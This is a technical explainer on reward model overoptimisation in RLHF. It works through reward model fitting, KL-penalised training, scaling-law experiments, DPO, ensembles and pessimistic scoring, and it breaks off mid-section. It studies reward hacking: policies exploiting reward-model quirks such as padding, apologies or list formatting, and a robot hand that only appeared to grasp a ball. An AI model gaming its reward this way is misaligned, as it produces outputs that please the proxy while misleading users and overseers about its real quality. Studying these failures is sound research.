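# Policies that overfit a reward model's quirks and fail on new inputs

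## How a policy is trained against a fixed reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks such as writing a clear summary or a helpful reply, where nobody can write down a rule for good work but most people recognise it when they see it. Training can take hundreds of thousands of outputs, too many for people to judge one by one, so engineers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judgements and then use its predictions as scores. Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs.

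A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. A policy trained against it for long enough can learn its errors along with the judgement. When this happens, the scores keep rising and training appears to be going well, but the policy later produces outputs that people dislike or fails on inputs that training never covered.

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from early work on control problems to the language models behind ChatGPT, which made the method famous. RLHF is now one of several training stages. It follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Many developers also run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Both the reward model and the checking program can have gaps, but it is easiest to see how a policy overfits to them with a learned reward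 model.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a company is building an assistant for cooking questions. Its engineers start with a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They give it a question, such as how to make an omelette, and sample two different replies. A labeller picks the better one, and labellers repeat this thousands of times. They compare replies because that is easier than scoring them. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a labeller may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident which of two is more accurate.

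The engineers then fit the reward model to the comparisons. It is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a question $x$ and a reply $y$. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the labellers' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

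If one omelette recipe scores 2.0 and another 1.0, the formula gives the higher-scoring recipe a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 3 gives 95 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller agreed with the model and 1.31 if the labeller picked the other recipe, so disagreements change the parameters more.

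The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every omelette recipe changes none of the predictions. A raw score therefore only ranks a reply against other replies to the same question and doesn't measure its quality. A reward model could rank ten bad recipes perfectly, and its scores would not show that all ten are bad.

### Raising the score

The engineers freeze the reward model, so its parameters don't change while the policy trains. Fresh comparisons would keep it up to date, but collecting them takes money and time. Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, produces replies to a batch of questions, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less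 so. This training raises the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. The loop doesn't measure the true reward, which is the quality the designers want.

Left to itself the loop tends to run to extremes, so engineers subtract a penalty for straying from the model that training started with, the reference policy. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

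The left-hand term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own replies. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat lowers the objective. According to the RLHF Book, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

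This trade-off has an exact solution, which Zhao derives. For a given question the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each reply's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference policy answers the omelette question with a long recipe 10 per cent of the time and a short one 90 per cent, and the long one scores higher by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the long recipe's share climbs to 45 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it passes 99.9 per cent. (Nobody can enumerate every possible reply, so in practice PPO only approximates this.) The arithmetic is the same whether the extra point reflects a better recipe or a mistake in the reward model. The penalty limits how far any score can move the policy, and it falls on deserved and undeserved scores alike.

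### Where the reward model's errors come from

Sometimes the reward model predicts the labellers' choices correctly, but the labels themselves favour the wrong thing. More labels of the same kind do not fix this error. Labellers may prefer a confident recipe to a correct one, or they may skim. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences also cover many qualities at once, which the reward model reduces to a single number.

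In other cases, the labellers chose well, but the reward model learned a feature that only accompanies quality. Zhao uses length as an example. If raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications, length predicts their choices, and a model fitted to those choices can end up rewarding length. A feature that earns a high score without improving the output is called an artifact, or quirk. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Comparisons alone often cannot rule out such misinterpretations, because raters can make the same choice for many reasons. When a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat, the label does not record how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity.

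A reward model also has to extrapolate. It scores any text, including text unlike anything the labellers read, and its training did little to constrain those scores. The RLHF Book mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) because an accident of the reward model's training gave those tokens a high score. Labellers would be very unlikely to prefer such a reply, and most likely never saw one.

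These three causes overlap. A policy can write an overlong recipe partly because labellers overrate detail, partly because the reward model scores length, and partly because the labelled data contains no recipes that long.

### Changes in the outputs and changes in the inputs

Say the labellers at the cooking company mostly compared recipes for weekday dinners, each between 100 and 300 words long, and the longer ones were better on average. Early in reinforcement learning, the replies grow from 150 words to 250, and they improve. Later they reach 900 words, with a history of the omelette and a page of serving suggestions. This is policy shift, in which the questions stay the same but the replies change until the frozen reward model is scoring a kind of text that its training data did not contain.

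After the assistant goes on sale, a user asks how to preserve green beans in jars, where a mistake can cause botulism. Training included no similar question, so this is an example of prompt shift, a change in the inputs. The reward model is no longer used at this stage. The policy answers in the style it learned in training, at length and with serving suggestions, and the botulism warning may come late in the answer or be missing.

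Both are distribution shifts, or differences between what training covered and what comes later. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the overall mismatch by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy, and point out that the two have different causes and need different remedies. For instance, a stronger KL penalty limits policy shift but cannot add questions about green beans to the training set.

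A bad answer about the beans has two possible explanations. The reward model may have scored padding too highly throughout training, so that the policy learned the wrong thing and an unusual question exposed it. Alternatively, every training score may have been deserved, because a chatty paragraph does no harm in a weekday recipe, and the policy generalised badly by keeping the habit where it does harm. In that case, changing the reward model's scores for weekday dinners would not help, because they were already right.

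### Whether to call it overfitting

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a lower true reward. Researchers disagree on whether it is a kind of overfitting, and the answer affects where engineers look for a fix.

In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert argues that overoptimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model memorises its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those and falls on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at its task of raising the reward model's score, even on validation data, but the score stops tracking user satisfaction. Lambert writes in *Lecture 9*, "It isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem." On this account, overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

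Other writers attribute the failure to generalise to the reward model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the proxy breaks down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point statistically, noting that accurate predictions on the labelled replies do not guarantee good behaviour on the replies that the optimised policy produces.

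Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the most detailed account in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement everywhere. Even with unlimited comparisons, the model therefore learns only the best fit to its training replies, which came from the reference policy. Different parameter values would generally fit a later policy's replies better. The frozen model thus trains the policy using an outdated fit, and more data from the reference policy does not correct this, as it would ordinary overfitting. This account partly supports Lambert's view, since the shift in replies causes lasting harm only because the reward model was imperfect to begin with.

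Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the same comparisons, without new labels, giving more weight to pairs of replies that the current policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy was. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, standard PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time. Three rounds of training with the refitted reward model raised that to 73.6 per cent. A larger reward model, which researchers call a gold reward, judged the summaries in place of human raters.

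The result supports the shift account, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty from the original model to the latest policy. In a comparison on a single random seed, moving the anchor while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any correction to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which alone reduces a millionfold ratio to about 1.014. Their small two-dimensional demonstration is clearer evidence, because the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs fell as the policy moved, and refitting without flattening brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

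An experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert recounts in the same lecture, also counts against a pure metric account. The researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. Late in training, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. If the labellers' taste had been the only fault, both models would have shared it and their scores should have kept rising together. The gap must come largely from what one model learned from its own half of the data or from chance in its training, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. Errors that both halves contain would not produce such a gap, so the experiment cannot detect them.

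Faulty labels and policy shift each explain cases that the other explains poorly. If raters like confident wrong answers, a reward model that accurately predicts their preferences will reward those answers even without policy shift, and refitting it to newer outputs changes nothing. But a faulty metric does not by itself explain why quality usually improves before it declines, or why staying near the reference policy helps. Policy shift explains both, because early replies still resemble the ones that labellers judged. The RLHF Book switches to the language of policy shift a chapter later, where it describes overoptimisation as a drop in out-of-distribution performance, meaning performance on kinds of material that the training data did not cover.

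Showing the original labellers outputs from late in training is a fairly direct way to find the cause of a particular failure. If they still pick the 900-word omelette recipe, the labels were at fault, and the company needs different instructions or different judges. If they reject it, the reward model failed to generalise, and training it on new comparisons that include such recipes should lower the recipe's score.

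## Measuring the rise and fall of true quality under optimisation

Labellers can diagnose a single failure from a few outputs late in training, but tracing how quality changes over a whole run requires judgements at many points, for many reward models, that are precise enough to detect small differences. Collecting that many human labels is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised policies against the smaller models, and recorded how the large model's score changed.

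The large model, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following assistant. The researchers used it to score pairs of replies and always recorded the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Since the gold score counts as the truth in this setup, any gap between it and the proxy score is the proxy's error, and measuring it takes almost no effort.

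### Best-of-n sampling and PPO

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters alone. With n at 16, the cooking assistant writes sixteen omelette recipes, the proxy scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. A larger n means a harder search for a high score. The recipes that users see no longer follow the policy's own distribution, and the KL divergence between the two depends only on n (strictly, the formula is an upper bound):

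$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0.

PPO changes the policy's parameters. It limits how far one round of training can move the policy, but each round starts from the already changed policy, so the drift accumulates. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

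Reinforcement learning therefore needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit on two tasks, while PPO fell well short. Best-of-n is impractical for a product, though, because getting near the top of the range took almost 10,000 replies per query.

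### The fitted curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $R$ as the average gold score, set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gains in true quality, and $\beta$ controls the losses that later overtake them. Both depend on the reward model and its data, and each optimisation method has its own pair of values.

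For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a value of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

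With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the gold score peaks at 0.80 when $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples. The score falls to 0.76 at 1,000 samples and to 0.53 at 60,000, about 400 times as many samples as at the peak. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at 0.90 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or 20 nats, and then declines more slowly than for best-of-n.

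Curves with two free coefficients can fit many datasets, so a successful prediction is more convincing evidence than a good fit. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the search to n = 60,000, the gold score followed the formula over the extra 4 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it cannot be right for the first steps of training, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

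### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every size and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, small reductions in it can move the peak substantially. In the example above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

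More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same data again did not make up for the shortage. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

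A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

KL penalties are common practice, but in this setup they did not improve the best quality available. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much as early stopping would. The paper cautions that this finding may be sensitive to its training settings. Early stopping takes less compute, but it requires knowing where the gold score peaks. The proxy score doesn't show the peak because it keeps rising, so finding it takes either fresh judgements during the run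 or a curve fitted to earlier ones.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training on a fixed dataset, which keeps the model close to the reference policy, can amplify reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) when the model later learns from its own scored outputs.

### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law into four types.

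Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both averaging zero. Selecting replies with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the average gold score among replies with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

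If the noise varies as much as the quality does, a proxy score of 2 means an average gold score of 1, and a proxy score of 4 means 2. The gap widens as the proxy score rises, but the gold score never falls, because it is always a positive fraction of the proxy score. Noise with a small enough bound gives nearly the same formula, because a high proxy score then requires high quality. If noise can add at most half a point, a reply that scores 4 must be worth at least 3.5. The experiment did find a fall in the gold score, so something other than independent Gaussian or tightly bounded noise must have caused it. The proof does not cover heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are rare but not negligible.

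They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, where a relation that held in the training data breaks down at the extremes, as with the 900-word omelette recipe. In causal Goodhart, the feature never produced the quality. For example, if careful cooks write recipes that are both longer and more reliable, padding a careless recipe makes it longer but no more reliable. The researchers expected this to look much like noise in their curves. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the laws might fail for models that can.

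On this reading, $\alpha$ reflects the regressional loss and $\beta$ mostly the extremal loss, so retraining the reward model during optimisation should reduce only the extremal loss. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the types separately, so it cannot confirm how much each contributes.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget in nats.

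Their argument treats the possible replies as a large pool whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies. The data contain no information about the others, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean, and no method of training can beat that. Only a share $p$ of the pool suits any given prompt, which lowers the ceiling a little. Separately, a policy that moves $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Whichever limit is lower applies:

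$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The budget should therefore grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks fitting the policy to the proxy's errors. One extra nat of useful budget requires $\log(pM') = \log(pM) + 1$, so $M' = eM$, or about 2.7 times the data. A company with 300,000 comparisons would need about 815,000, and if its budget had been 10 nats, the extra nat would raise the ceiling by about 5 per cent.

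That factor comes from the upper bound. The provably achievable gain has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in the same place, and by that formula an extra nat would require $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much data. The two bounds have the same shape, but how much more data an extra nat requires remains uncertain.

The experiment used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers searched up to 8,192 replies per prompt with each proxy and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. The predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks with clean labels, and 94.7 to 96.3 per cent with random errors in a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, while $\log M$ came closer. The tests could not distinguish $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log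 M}$ for the smallest proxy, but with clean labels they favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger ones.

Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the number of prompts from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest, so the amount of data grew along with its variety. The results may be due as much to covering more kinds of question as to collecting more labels.

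In this model, if the proxy gave every reply its expected gold reward, given the comparisons, optimising against it would raise true quality until the information in the data was used up, and quality would then level off without declining. Limited data alone therefore can't explain a decline, which requires a proxy that scores some replies higher than the evidence supports.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

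Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each question}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty. The constant cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's, so engineers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but the problem does not necessarily disappear.

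Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. They trained summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, at seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n formula, so these results give no reason to prefer either.

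The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest took longer to do so. This differs from Gao's finding that policy size hardly mattered, probably because under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

The comparisons also don't determine how much probability a policy gives to replies outside the data. Suppose one labeller prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen reply C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is the same for a policy that gives almost all its probability to C and splits the rest evenly between A and B as for one that splits all of it evenly between A and B. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy version of the problem, probability moved to sequences that were not in the data.

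### What ensembles and pessimistic scores recover

If one reward model makes an error, another may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine several models' scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The mean is the least cautious, since one badly inflated score can pull it up. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the reply. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this idea to DPO by taking the lowest of several implicit rewards.

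Ensembles of reward models help to a limited extent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used ensembles of five reward models to choose the best of several summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the untuned policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. Five models that shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed of the last training stage raised this to 87.3 per cent, and five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent.

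Ensembles stop helping where all their reward models make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50 per cent of an assistant's replies were in list form, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so neither averaging the scores nor penalising disagreement could remove them.

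A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If $J$ models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, using five models reduces the variance to 0.6 of a single model's, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. In one of their audits, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the matching result for policies. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches one trained on the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches one trained on that bias.

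In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, a weak model wrote 32 answers to each question and reward models chose among them. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single models, and no more elaborate way of combining scores did reliably better. The average picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the questions, although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the 32. The test covered only one small answer-writing model and one task.

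Under pessimistic scoring, a reply should get a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026). This uncertainty is hard to detect because comparing reward models doesn't reveal errors they share. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) look for unusual replies instead. They train a small network on ordinary replies to predict the reward model's internal features, then subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reply's score. The error tends to be larger on unusual replies, which lowers their scores more.

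They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and tested it on both GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
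| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the fall. But the penalty alone, which doesn't measure quality, did nearly as well there and did better on the harder tasks, where the reward model's scores were doing harm. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical replies. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong answer dropped from first place among 1,000 to 996th, probably because it lacked the required answer format. An excellent but unusual reply would presumably drop too. Yu and colleagues similarly object that an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected replies near the original, prevents the fall but also passes over better answers that are slightly unusual.

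### What a gold model cannot show about people

Experiments with a gold model measure how far a reward model departs from the labels it was trained on, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as the labellers would have scored that as a success.

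An example from the paper shows that the gold score, which the experiment treats as true quality, can favour a worse answer. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which got 0.55.

Gold labels also come from a single score, so unlike human labels they can never be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added was independent from one comparison to the next, unlike the biases that human labellers share. They leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

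A gold model may also share the proxies' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. The policies looked better under this model than under a separate language model, which revealed more reward hacking. Researchers can also mistake noise in the gold model for a proxy error, since Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single gold model looks exactly like an error that all the proxies share. They also found that the rankings from two candidate gold models of different families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The measured peak on open-ended prompts, the kind RLHF was meant to handle, may therefore depend on which model researchers use as gold.

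## How a small reward error becomes a large policy failure

In the scaling experiments, true quality fell while the proxy score rose. A policy that can write any text has too many possible replies for anyone to trace the cause reply by reply, but three replies are few enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The three-reply example shows how a reward model that is nearly right on average can produce a bad policy, and it gives some numbers to apply the general theorems to.

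### Deriving the best policy under a KL penalty

For a single question, with $r(y)$ as the proxy reward of reply $y$, the formula given earlier for the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by taking logarithms, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the training objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

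$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the objective is highest at $\pi=\pi^{*}$. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and calls the change an exponential tilt. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over replies and that training finds the optimum.

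Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes $Z$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the result to explain reward hacking:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds that the policy gives one reply rather than another depend on how common each reply was to begin with and on the gap between their proxy scores, not directly on the true reward.

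### Three replies to a cooking question

Suppose the cooking assistant has three possible replies: a good recipe, a plain one, and an artifact reply that pads out the serving suggestions and leaves out a step. The reward model scores the first two correctly but badly overrates the third.

| Reply | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
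| Artifact | 0.01 | −2 | 3 |

The error on the artifact is 5, but the reference policy writes the artifact only once in a hundred replies, so the mean error is 0.05. If the company tested the reward model on pairs of different replies from the reference policy, the model would rank 96 per cent of the pairs correctly.

The next table shows the formula's results at three penalty strengths. At $\beta=2$, the three probabilities are proportional to $0.50\,e^{0.5}$, $0.49$ and $0.01\,e^{1.5}$.

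| Penalty | Good | Plain | Artifact | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.92 | −0.53 | 1.74 |

With a strong penalty, the policy replaces plain recipes with good ones and the artifact stays rare. As the penalty weakens, the policy runs out of plain recipes to replace, but the artifact keeps becoming more common. At $\beta=0.5$, it appears in about half of all replies. The drift at that point is 1.74 nats, slightly less than best-of-16 sampling produces.

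Differentiating the tilted average shows where the peak lies. As $1/\beta$ grows, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current policy:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(R,\,r)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward. The covariance starts at 0.19, because good recipes outscore plain ones and artifacts are rare. It reaches zero at about $\beta=1.8$, where the true reward peaks at 0.54, and is negative from then on. The mix of replies has changed under a fixed reward model, and in the new mix a higher score goes with lower quality.

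### The same policy on new inputs

An engineer who tried several penalties and checked quality by hand might well choose $\beta=2$, which is close to the best setting. Now suppose users ask about preserving food, and on these questions the reference policy writes good replies with probability 0.45, plain ones with 0.45 and artifacts with 0.10. Each kind of reply has the same true and proxy rewards as before.

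If training multiplied the odds between the three kinds of reply by fixed factors, and the policy applies the same factors to these questions, the artifact's share rises from 10 to 27 per cent and the true reward falls from 0.25 to −0.09. A setting that helped in training does harm here, even without further training.

No other value of $\beta$ would have helped. On the new inputs, the covariance starts at −0.34 and stays negative however weak the penalty becomes, so any amount of this training makes the replies to those inputs worse. Tests on training questions would not reveal the problem, because the trained policy is better than the reference policy on those questions.

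It is a strong assumption that the tilt carries over. Training adjusts a network's parameters, so the network might write artifacts more or less often on unfamiliar questions than fixed factors would imply. The example still holds if some of the habit transfers and the reference policy was already more prone to it on the new questions.

### Why low error does not mean low regret

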